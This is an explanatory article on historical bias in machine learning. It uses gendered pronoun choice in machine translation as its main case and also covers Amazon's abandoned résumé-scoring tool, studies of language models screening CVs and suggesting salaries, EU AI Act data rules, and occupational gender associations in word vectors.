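# Historical bias in training data: how accurate models reproduce discrimination, with machine translation as the main case

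## What historical bias is and how a translation system chooses a pronoun

The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" means that someone is a doctor, without specifying whether that person is a man or a woman. Turkish has a single third-person pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it", as the news site Quartz explained. English usually makes the writer choose. Google Translate used to choose "he is a doctor", but "she" for the same sentence about a nurse. Writing for Google, Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, acknowledged both outputs and attributed them to societal biases that its models can reflect. According to Kuczmarski (2018), in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, translations also skewed masculine for "strong" and feminine for "beautiful". Users complained publicly in 2017, and in December 2018 Google began to show both versions for some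 sentences.

A system can produce such output without any fault in its engineering. If most sentences about doctors in its training text use "he", then "he" is the most likely word, and a system that learns its data well will reproduce it. Researchers call this historical bias, the source of harm that remains even when data are perfectly sampled and measured, because the world they describe is or was unjust. It affects hiring software and image search as well as translation. Translation is a convenient place to study it because the system's choice of gender is easy to see when it translates a genderless pronoun into a gendered one. Translation is also used on a large scale, with Google alone translating around a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026).

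### Historical bias and two problems that resemble it

The definition above follows *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), which sorts the harms of machine learning by the stage of the work at which each arises. Historical bias exists before anyone collects any data, and a model that carries it can describe the world correctly and still injure a group. An earlier version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), called historical bias a "normative concern with the state of the world" and gave an example that shows why no statistical test will find it. In 2018, women ran 5 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. To decide whether an image search for "CEO" should show the same proportion of women, somebody has to judge how a faithful result would affect people. According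 to the 2019 paper, Google did change its results to show a higher proportion of women.

Representation bias, by contrast, arises when the data hold too few examples of some group for the model to work well on it. About 45 per cent of the 1.2 million labelled pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, came from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. A classifier trained on it did markedly worse at recognising subjects such as bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India. Measurement bias arises when the data record a poor substitute for what they are meant to measure. For example, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend uses arrests as a measure of crime, but police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there.

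The distinction matters because collecting more data, the obvious remedy, fixes only one of these biases. Suresh and Guttag's notation shows why. Let *X* be the features of interest and *Y* the outcome to be predicted, both taken over a whole target population of size *N*. A sampling function *s* selects the *n* cases that end up in the dataset. Two more functions, *r* and *t*, convert the intended features and outcomes into ones that can be recorded, and the model learns from those records. Representation bias comes from *s*, or from a badly chosen target population. Measurement bias comes from *r* and *t*. Historical bias lies in the distribution of *X* and *Y* across the entire population, so even a perfectly representative sample can reproduce it.

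If 80 per cent of all the sentences ever written about doctors use "he", a random sample of 100 sentences will estimate that share with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. With 10,000 sentences, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. As the sample grows, the estimate converges on 80 per cent, so collecting more of the same text will not move it towards 50.

Suresh and Guttag illustrate the same logic with a story about two colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women, adds more women's records, and sees it improve. Her co-worker, whose model rates too few women as suitable laboratory technicians, also adds more women but sees no change. His labels are ratings that people gave earlier candidates, and the new examples come with the same kind of ratings. Strictly, this is measurement bias, because the ratings are a proxy for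 ability, but the reason extra data doesn't help also applies to historical bias. The new cases pass through the same process that shaped the old ones. They say it can help to adjust *s* deliberately, sampling some cases more and others less so that the dataset no longer mirrors the population.

The Turkish doctor example can fall under more than one of Suresh and Guttag's categories, which they say are not mutually exclusive. The classification depends on what the training text is meant to represent. The text may be an accurate sample of what people write, in which case the fault lies in what they wrote. But it is distorted as evidence about doctors, because writers do not mention male and female doctors in proportion to their numbers. The first reading is more natural for translation, because a translation system's job is to produce the sentences people would write.

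### From sentence pairs to a single output

Google Translate began in 2006 with statistical methods and in 2016 moved to neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers. A classic neural translation system starts with source sentences paired with existing translations. Kuczmarski puts the number of these examples from the web in the hundreds of millions.

During training the system receives a source sentence *x* and must predict its translation *y* one word at a time (in practice, one fragment of a word at a time). At each position it assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary, given the source and the words already in place. The probability of the whole translation is the product of these steps:

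*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × *p*(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *x*) × …

Training adjusts the numbers inside the network so that the translations people wrote become more probable. When the system translates the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" into English, it chooses the gender with the first word, "he" or "she". After "he", the words "is a doctor" are almost certain to follow.

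Suppose a share *q* of the training pairs whose source looks like this one have "he" in the English, and the rest have "she". If the model gives "he" the probability *p*, its average penalty is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the proportions in its text. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. In the ideal case, a well-trained translator would be calibrated to its corpus, including any injustice in it.

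A second component, the decoder, turns these probabilities into a single sentence, which is all the user sees. The simplest decoder takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search, the usual refinement, keeps several partial translations as it goes and returns the one with the highest score. Both methods favour the more probable pronoun, so one that appears in only a majority of the training examples can appear in every translation. The alternative is sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability, so a pronoun with a 20 per cent chance appears about one time in five.

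Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, measured how the search step affects pronouns. They translated German into English and compared beam search with sampling at the same BLEU score, a common measure of how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a human one. Where the human translation had "she", sampling recovered the word 35 per cent of the time and beam search 4 per cent. Beam search also turned feminine pronouns into masculine ones more often, and never did the reverse. Part of the gap may reflect a worse model, because they equalised the scores by cutting the beam search model's training to a third of one pass through the data. But a second test used fully trained models and also found that beam search favours the more frequent form, which in English text is usually "he". From English into German, it raised the share of feminine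 pronouns, because German "sie" also means "they" and "you" and is therefore more common.

General-purpose language models have since taken over much of this work, and Google Translate now runs partly on the company's Gemini models. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) describes how such models train mostly on text in single languages, then on instructions, after which they can translate as one of many tasks. They still work by assigning probabilities to the next word. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three such models, each with 7 billion adjustable numbers. The models translated English sentences about people in various occupations, with every "he" and "she" replaced by "they". In Italian, the noun or its article had to show a gender, and two of the models made about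 85 per cent of the gendered forms masculine. The third, which had extra training on translation instructions, still made 75 per cent of them masculine.

A translation system can produce figures like these in two ways. With a *masculine default*, it chooses the masculine whenever gender is unstated, whatever the occupation. With a *stereotyped choice*, it chooses the gender that people associate with the occupation or trait. "He is a doctor" is consistent with both, while "She is a nurse" is consistent only with a stereotyped choice.

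### Why the source cannot settle the question

Languages differ in how much gender they require. In genderless languages such as Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, third-person pronouns do not mark gender; *Translate With Care* (2025) gives Finnish "hän" and Turkish "o" as examples. These languages express gender chiefly through words for relatives, such as "mother" and "son". In grammatical-gender languages such as Italian, Spanish and German, nouns, articles and adjectives that refer to people usually mark gender. English lies between the two. It marks gender in its pronouns and in a few pairs such as "waiter" and "waitress", but not in most nouns, as *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (2023) explains. A translator may therefore have to add gender when translating from a genderless language into English, or from English into a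 grammatical-gender language. For example, "The professor helped the kid" is neutral in English, but a translator into Spanish must choose between "profesor" and "profesora" and also choose a gender for the child.

Turkish can leave the pronoun out entirely. Johnson gives the example "Biliyor mu?", which can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?". He estimated that about 10 per cent of the Turkish text people submitted to Google Translate could have both a feminine and a masculine translation.

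In all these cases the sentence lacks the fact needed to choose a pronoun, so better language skills would not help. A human translator would look at the rest of the document or ask the author. A system that translates one sentence in isolation can do neither, so whatever tips it towards "he" must come from its training. English can leave gender open with singular "they", but a system that imitates its training text will offer "they" only if that text made it likely. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, defined bias as making a gender choice that the source does not specify. By that definition, "she is a doctor" is as biased as "he is a doctor". A single output cannot show a tendency, so *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), which tests translation from Basque, looks for a systematic preference across many sentences.

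Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, argue that a good system should be uncertain about gender when the source is ambiguous. Their ideal model would give the Spanish masculine and feminine articles equal probability when translating "protester" from an English text that doesn't indicate the person's gender. They drew 128 translations of each test sentence from several systems, in four target languages, and measured how much the translations varied. Systems that did well when the gender was clear did not necessarily become more uncertain when it was ambiguous.

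The even split is a defensible value judgement. If 80 per cent of the protesters in a corpus are men, a model calibrated to that corpus would fail this test because it reproduced the proportion accurately.

### Four meanings of "accurate"

Arguments about biased translation often stall because the two sides mean different things by "accuracy". The word has at least four meanings in these arguments, and the translation "he is a doctor" can be accurate under some of them but not others.

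A model is **accurate to the training text** when its probabilities match the proportions in the sentences it learned from. Training aims for this match, and it is what defenders of a system mean when they say the system only reflects its data. But the match applies to the model's probabilities, and the output after decoding can be much more lopsided than the text.

A system is **accurate on held-out translations** if it scores well on sentence pairs that its builders kept out of training. Developers base most engineering decisions on such scores, but the scores are weak evidence about gender. A pronoun is one word among many, so a wrong one barely lowers the score. And if the test translations come from the same kind of writing as the training text, they share its skew, so a system can score higher by guessing the more common pronoun. Roberts and colleagues found that switching a fully trained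 model from sampling to search added 14 BLEU points, so a developer who looks only at the score has good reason to keep search, even though it produces "she" less often.

A translation can also be **accurate to who does the job today**, as measured by employment figures, and these can contradict the training text. In *Gender bias in machine learning*, Menis–Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) compared European labour statistics with some 200,000 pieces of text in English, French and Greek and found large discrepancies. Women now outnumber men among doctors in Europe as a whole, but doctors in the text are typically men. A translation that makes a plumber masculine matches both the text and the workforce. The researchers still count this as bias, though of a different type, because the translation repeats a real scarcity of women in the job.

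In one sense, a translation is accurate if its pronoun is right for the person in the sentence. When somebody writes "o bir doktor" about a particular doctor, the English pronoun is right or wrong about that individual, whatever percentage of doctors are men. If 95 per cent of surgeons in a country were men, "he" would still be wrong for every surgeon who is a woman, and the reader of the translation would have no warning. This sense doesn't apply to an isolated test sentence with no real person behind it, which is why Manna and colleagues write that in their neutral sentences "there is no notion of correctness". In ordinary use there is nearly always a real person, and the text may reveal their gender a paragraph earlier. Researchers have mostly ignored this context. Of the 133 papers Savoldi and colleagues reviewed, 118 worked on single sentences.

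People who use a translation system generally want the fourth kind of accuracy. The second kind is the easiest for developers to measure, and training produces something close to the first.

### Two kinds of harm

Following earlier work, Suresh and Guttag divide harms into two kinds. *Allocative harm* withholds resources such as money, jobs or services from a group. *Representational harm* stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group, whether or not anyone loses resources. In the 2019 version of their paper, they illustrate the difference with a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often beside African American names. The advertisements cause representational harm by spreading a stereotype. They also cause allocative harm if a lender sees them and turns applicants down.

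Most of the harm from a mistaken pronoun is representational. A system that renders doctors as men and nurses as women repeats a stereotype, and if women doctors seldom appear in its translations, it also under-represents them. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) lists both as forms of representational harm. Manna and colleagues, however, classify the under-representation of women in male-dominated professions as allocative harm, apparently because of what it might lead to. That stretches the term, because a translated text with too few women engineers does not in itself deny anyone an engineering job. The claim that it contributes to such denials needs separate evidence.

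Poorer service is a clearer case of allocative harm under the definitions here, since some people get less use out of the same product. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) points out that a system with one default translation fails the users who need the other form, and treats this as a harm separate from the stereotype. Savoldi and colleagues mention that getting correct feminine translations can also take extra revision. Someone has to spend time on that revision even if it removes every wrong pronoun before publication.

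## Résumé screening trained on past hiring decisions

Hiring software can cause allocative harm directly, because a low score may keep an applicant from getting the job. A well-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Reuters first reported the case in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), citing five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

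### Amazon's experimental tool

Amazon began the work in 2014 with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The team wanted software that could search the web for promising candidates and rate each from one to five stars. One of Dastin's sources said the ideal was an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the five people to hire. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

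Amazon trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to common skills such as writing computer code. A skill that nearly every applicant lists can't distinguish one applicant from another, so a model's scores have to depend on other differences. These models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

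Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models could still sort people in other discriminatory ways. By the start of 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team because executives had lost hope for the project. Apart from showing gender bias, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were close to random.

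The near-random results make the tool a doubtful example of an accurate model that reproduces discrimination, because a model that produces them has not learned much about hiring. Dastin describes only patterns in submitted résumés and doesn't say what outcome the models learned to predict, although people often retell the case as if the software had been trained on past hiring decisions. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman takes the tool to have looked for résumés resembling those in its training data. Such a system could mark down "women's" simply because the word was rare in that data, even if managers had treated every woman fairly.

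The tool's effect on applicants is also unclear. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". It did not elaborate, but it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Dastin does not say how many applicants the tool scored, or report any case of a woman losing a job because of it. One source said that a much reduced version was still used for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles.

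Other systems do learn explicitly from hiring outcomes. Bied, Gaillac and colleagues, for example, studied gender fairness in a job recommender that learns from past hires, a joint project with the French public employment service. Real systems use many features, so an invented case shows the mechanism more clearly.

### Fifty men and fifty women

Suppose 50 men and 50 women applied for a job, all equally able to do it, and the managers hired 40 of the men and 20 of the women. A developer trains a model on their files, which differ only in gender, to predict whether an applicant was hired. The model's best estimate is 0.8 for a man (40/50) and 0.4 for a woman (20/50). The model is perfectly calibrated, because the managers hired 80 per cent of the people it scores at 0.8 and 40 per cent of those it scores at 0.4.

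An employer that uses these scores to rank 100 similar applicants, 50 men and 50 women, will put every man above every woman. If it has 60 posts to fill, it will hire 50 men and 10 women, half as many women as the managers hired. With 50 posts, it will hire no women. Ranking turns a moderate preference in the hiring record into almost a fixed rule, much as beam search does in translation.

The usual test of accuracy would not expose the problem. If the model that uses gender predicts "hired" for every score above 0.5, it is right about the 40 men who got jobs and the 30 women who did not, or 70 people out of 100. A model that ignores gender gives everyone 0.6, predicts that all 100 got jobs, and is right about only 60. A developer who picks the model that best matches the hiring record will therefore keep gender as an input. But all 100 applicants could do the job, so if the models are judged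 on who could do it, the one that ignores gender is right about everyone and the other is right about only the 50 men.

As with the sentences about doctors, more data of the same kind will not help. The same managers would hire about 40 per cent of any additional women, so the model's estimate would stay about the same.

The developer might delete the gender field instead. But suppose that 20 of the women, and none of the men, mention a women's club or college. The managers hired 8 of those 20 women and 52 of the other 80 applicants, so the model learns to prefer résumés without such a mention. If the developer removes those mentions too, the model can still learn to prefer words that men use more often. Suppose that 30 men and 10 women use the verb "executed". If the managers considered only gender, they hired 28 of those 40 people and 32 of the other 60.

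| What the model can still use | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender field | 0.80 for 50 men | 0.40 for 50 women |
| Mention of a women's club or college | 0.65 for 50 men and 30 women | 0.40 for 20 women |
| The verb "executed" | 0.70 for 30 men and 10 women | 0.53 for 20 men and 40 women |

Each stand-in is weaker than the field it replaces, but a model can combine the small signals from the hundreds of words in a real résumé. Amazon's engineers faced this problem when they neutralised particular terms. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites studies suggesting that employers also infer gender from the remaining signals in anonymised résumés. A developer could keep deleting words until nothing correlated with gender, but some of those words would describe real qualifications.

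### The same record with a different history

Different events can produce the same hiring numbers. Suppose the job really requires five years' experience, and the managers hired everyone who had it and nobody else. Forty of the men had it but only 20 of the women, because earlier employers had kept women out of the junior posts where people gain it. Unpaid care can have a similar effect. Seo and Chung write in *When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report, that care work leaves women less time to learn new skills. A table of these hiring decisions that listed only gender and outcome would be identical to the one from the biased managers.

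The case of the biased managers is partly measurement bias. The employer wants to know who can do the work, but the record contains the managers' opinions, which underrate the women. A fair test of the work would give a better label, and a model trained on it would score men and women equally. The case also involves historical bias, because the managers' prejudice was itself an injustice in the world. If the task were to predict what those managers would do, the record would be accurate, and historical bias would be the only fault.

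Where the women lack experience, the record correctly shows who had experience and who got the job. There is no measurement error to correct, so this is historical bias in the strict sense. Giving the model each person's experience helps some individuals, because an experienced woman then gets the same score as an experienced man, whereas a model given only gender would score her 0.4. Women as a group still get a third of the jobs. The people hired gain more experience, so the gap can carry over into the next round of hiring.

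Actual hiring records probably reflect both managers' bias and real differences in opportunity. The paper on résumé language reviews experiments in which women received fewer callbacks than men with equivalent résumés, and others in which raters judged female students less competent than male students with identical résumés. Those findings are consistent with bias among managers, while Seo and Chung's argument about care points to real differences in opportunity. An employer can't easily separate the two in its own files, because it never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed.

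### What a fair system would have to do

The American rule against *disparate impact* seems well suited to this problem. Under it, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it harms one group much more than others, even when nobody intended that. By a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a success rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of another's is evidence of such an impact. In the worked example, the rates are 0.4 and 0.8, a ratio of one half. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. The applicant can then try to show that the employer refused a less harmful alternative that would have served the same purpose.

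Barocas and Selbst (2016) argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that predictive software fits this defence too easily. It is designed to find features that correlate with outcomes at work, so an employer can often show that the scores are job-related, even if the correlations come from past prejudice. In the case where the women lack experience, the defence would probably succeed, because experience does predict performance. An applicant assessed by the model trained on the biased managers' decisions could reply that "was hired" is a poor measure of ability, but she would need evidence that the employer's records might not contain.

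Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace such disputes to assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. They distinguish the qualities a decision should rest on, such as ability, from the features a dataset records, such as a manager's verdict. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the recorded features closely reflect the underlying qualities. Under this assumption, a fair procedure gives similar decisions to people with similar records. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups hardly differ in the underlying qualities, so a large gap in the records must be a distortion. A fair procedure then equalises results between the groups. The paper shows that a procedure built on one assumption can discriminate if the other is true.

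The applicants judged by the biased managers are assumed to be equally able, so trusting the data would be a mistake. Where the women lack experience, the data are accurate about experience, and "we're all equal" looks false as a description of the applicants. Friedler and colleagues allow for another reading, in which groups may differ now but an employer should act as if they did not, because the difference comes from circumstances outside the applicants' control. Better data could not refute that reading, because it is a moral claim about who should bear the burden of earlier exclusion.

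Many fairness tests rest on an unstated position in this argument. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) call a measure *bias preserving* if a model that reproduced the record perfectly would always pass it, because such a measure uses past outcomes as the standard of correctness. Equal error rates are an example, since a model that picked exactly the 40 men and 20 women whom the managers hired would make no errors about either group. The same model would fail a test of equal selection rates, which they call *bias transforming*. To pass that test with 60 posts, the employer would have to hire 30 men and 30 women.

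Bias-preserving measures can still catch some faults. The model that rejects everyone with a score below 0.5 accepts all 40 men the managers hired but none of the 20 women they hired, so it fails a test of equal error rates. But a developer could fix this fault and still have a model that faithfully copies the managers' decisions. Wachter and colleagues argue that European discrimination law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as to avoid adding to it. They therefore think a developer who relies on a bias-preserving measure for important decisions should have to justify the choice.

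Employers can reasonably reply that they need accurate predictions because they need people who can do the work. This reply is strongest where the women lack experience. Hiring 30 men and 30 women would then mean hiring 10 women without the necessary experience and turning away 10 men who have it. If doing the job badly is dangerous, that could harm customers and the new recruits as well as the employer. The reply is weaker if a short training course would make up for the missing experience, or if the employer demands more experience than the job needs.

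A model trained on biased managers' hiring decisions can predict those decisions very well and still predict job performance poorly. If ability varied among the applicants, such a model would rank a weak man above a strong woman, which would hurt the employer too. But the employer's self-interest won't always correct the bias. All 100 applicants in the example can do the job, so an employer that hires 50 men and no women gets a competent workforce and has no commercial reason to notice the discrimination.

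### Language models as résumé writers and screeners

A general-purpose language model can score a résumé without any training on a company's own hiring record. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026, reports an experiment on such models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, randomly assigning the gender in each prompt. The models then rated candidates and suggested salaries.

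Across all occupations, the average gap between men's and women's screening scores was close to zero. But in occupations where women hold at most 10 per cent of posts, women scored about 2.7 per cent lower than men, according to Antipov (2026) in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a Russian trade-press account. Where women hold more than 80 per cent of posts, they scored higher than men by about the same amount. These gaps cancel out in the overall average, so an auditor who looked only at that figure would miss both.

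A small difference in scores can matter more once an employer sets a cut-off, because when many candidates have nearly the same score, a slight reduction is enough to push some of them below it. In a simulated first round of selection for the most male-dominated jobs, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School calls the differences small but warns that they could add up over thousands or millions of applications. The candidates were fictional, and the experiments used English and the American labour market, so the 4.8-point gap doesn't measure how many real women have lost interviews.

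The study also tested the models' writing separately from their judgments. The résumés they wrote for women more often stressed friendliness, helpfulness and a willingness to take on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier correctly identified the gender given in the prompt 81 per cent of the time. The wording was a stand-in for gender, as in the worked example, but here the models had supplied it themselves. The models could also score the same document differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender. A woman could therefore be at a disadvantage both when a model wrote her résumé and when a model assessed it.

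Changing only the gender on a résumé is a strong test because the candidate's stated qualifications stay the same. An employer could defend a lower score for a woman with less experience as an accurate prediction, but not when the experience on the page is identical. At best, the lower score would be an accurate guess about what a biased manager might do.

Models can also invent the experience listed on a résumé. Stanford University (2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical people and portrayed the women as younger and less experienced than the men, although it had started from the same information. In the PNAS experiment, detailed facts about a candidate's education and work reduced the differences between the résumés, presumably because the models had less to fill in, but the bias in scoring remained. A simple instruction to be gender-neutral changed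 almost nothing, while an instruction to favour women raised their scores by more than 20 per cent, according to Carrasco Farré. He says many companies rely on instructions of this sort.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found a similar pattern by occupation. Using 332,044 real job advertisements, they asked several mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Women did worse in male-dominated occupations and better in female-associated ones. Most of the models also favoured men overall, especially for better-paid jobs, so the near-zero average in the PNAS study does not hold for language models in general. The question format may explain some of the difference, since a forced choice between equal candidates can reveal a preference that would barely change a score.

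Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) generated more than 14,000 CVs modelled on the Mexican labour market and switched only the candidate's name and stated gender. Women's CVs scored higher when relabelled as men's for traditionally masculine jobs such as truck driving, and men's CVs scored higher when relabelled as women's for nursing and primary teaching. Historical bias can therefore keep men out of jobs too, although Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's result on pay suggests that the jobs it keeps women out of are often better paid.

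The results on pay are more consistently unfavourable to women. When the PNAS prompts stated the candidate's gender, the models suggested salaries 1.6 per cent lower for women on average, or about 79 dollars on a monthly salary of 5,000. In occupations with an especially large gender pay gap, the difference could reach about 186 dollars. Antipov reports that when the prompts used names instead of stating gender, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 tended to suggest more. A woman who assumes the suggested salary is neutral may ask for less at her interview.

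*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested four models with 80,000 queries that indicated gender only by name. All four recommended higher salary targets for men, by an average of 5,820 dollars. The gap ranged from 1,594 dollars for Llama 3.3 70B to 15,915 dollars for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an employer or job-seeker can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

Findings can also shift as a project develops. The PNAS paper appears to have grown out of work at Bocconi University in Milan. Elass (2024) registered a plan there, titled *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, to produce 45,000 CVs, with a third condition in which the model received no information about gender. In a December 2024 seminar abstract with the same title, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that leading models discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated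 or highly unequal occupations. The PNAS paper reports an average effect near zero. Newer models may explain the change, but both the abstract and the paper report a disadvantage for women in male-dominated jobs.

### What EU law requires of the training data

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Carrasco Farré argues that auditors should therefore examine such systems occupation by occupation. Article 10 of the Act requires developers of these systems to use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the purpose. Those requirements alone would not help the women in the worked example, because a record of 40 men and 20 women hired can be a complete and representative account of what happened. But Article 10 also requires developers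 to look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. It doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). In the meantime, employers must still follow ordinary discrimination law, whatever software they use.

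General translation tools are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 10 does not cover them. Even a translation tool used in recruitment may not count as high-risk, because the Act's preamble gives translating initial documents as an example of a preparatory task. Suppliers of general-purpose language models, many of which can translate, have separate duties to document their training data, including any methods they used to detect identifiable biases. Those duties do not require them to correct a model that always translates Turkish's gender-neutral pronoun as "he" when it refers to a doctor.

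## Word vectors that match employment statistics

A model trained on hiring decisions learns from a record of who got the job. The gender associations in a large body of ordinary text can also follow employment statistics closely, even though nobody writes novels, news stories or web pages to count the men and women in an occupation. The best evidence comes from *word vectors*, which are older than today's language models. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from the words that appear near it.

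### How a vector shows gender

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used word vectors that other researchers had made with a program called GloVe. The program processed about 840 billion words from the web and gave each of 2.2 million distinct words a vector of 300 numbers. It adjusted the numbers so that the similarity between two vectors reflected how likely the two words were to occur close together. It had no labels marking "nurse" as a job or "she" as referring to a woman. If "nurse" often appears near "she" and "her", its vector comes to point in much the same direction as theirs.

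*Cosine similarity* measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. To calculate it, multiply the numbers in matching positions, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + …) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

With two numbers instead of 300, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have a length of 5. The products of their matching numbers add up to 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Two vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), have a similarity of 0.

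To measure the gender of an occupation word *w*, Caliskan and her co-authors compared it with eight female words (female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers, daughter) and eight male ones (male, man, boy, brother, he, him, his, son). The score is

score(*w*) = (average similarity to the female words − average similarity to the male words) / standard deviation of all 16 similarities

Suppose, using invented numbers and only two words on each side, that the similarity of "nurse" is 0.42 to "she", 0.36 to "woman", 0.34 to "man" and 0.28 to "he". The female average is 0.39 and the male average 0.31, a difference of 0.08. All four similarities average 0.35 and lie 0.07, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.07 away from it, so their standard deviation is √((0.0049 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.0049) / 4) = 0.05. The score is 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6. A positive score means that the word is closer to the female words than to the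 male ones, and a negative score means the reverse. No word can score above 2 or below −2. A score of 1.6 puts "nurse" far towards the female end of the scale, but it isn't a percentage and doesn't measure how many nurses are women.

### Fifty occupations and a set of prejudices

The researchers compared these scores with 2015 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Because each vector stands for a single word, they shortened job titles of several words where they could ("chemical engineer" became "engineer") and dropped the rest. Across 50 occupations, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of workers who were women, which means that a straight-line fit accounts for about 81 per cent of the variation in women's share between occupations.

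First names gave a similar result. For 50 names that both men and women use, such as Kelly, Jordan and Tracy, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 census. Caliskan and colleagues also scored the occupations again with vectors that a different program had learned from different text, Google News. The new scores correlated with the first set at 0.88, so the finding does not depend on one program or one collection of text.

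The same vectors also reproduced prejudices that psychologists had measured in people. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair concepts, such as female names and words about the family. The researchers used cosine similarity in place of reaction time. In one online version of the test, taken by 38,797 people, participants paired female names more readily with family and male names with careers. In the vectors, too, female names were closer to words like "wedding" and male names to words like "salary". Female words were closer to words about the arts than to words about mathematics or science. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. The researchers connect this pattern to an earlier experiment on which job applicants employers invite to interview.

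Caliskan and colleagues call the association between "nurse" and women *veridical*, meaning truthful, because it reflects the current distribution of men and women across jobs. An association between African American names and unpleasantness reflects no such fact, but a program that learns from nearby words calculates both in the same way. In *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the draft paper, Narayanan separates harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasantness, from prejudices and from facts about the world. He counts gender gaps in occupations as facts "even if they reflect historical injustices that we wish to mitigate", and writes that algorithms "don't have a good way of telling these apart".

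An accurate association can also be useful in one task and harmful in another. Caliskan and colleagues give the example of a historian who wants to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work. The historian needs the association, but an employer who uses it to judge applicants will discriminate. For this reason they were sceptical of removing gender from the vectors. They thought this would damage meaning and accuracy, and that prejudice could still return through related words. People also disagree about what counts as prejudice, and their views change.

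The researchers concluded that because designers cannot remove all prejudice from what a system learns, they must compensate for it in what the system does, much as people can hold an association but choose to act fairly. They said they had no simple algorithm for this, and also recommended choosing training text with as little prejudice as possible. In *Biased bots*, Princeton Engineering's announcement of the paper's 2017 publication in *Science*, Narayanan proposed treating biases as part of language and deciding explicitly which are acceptable.

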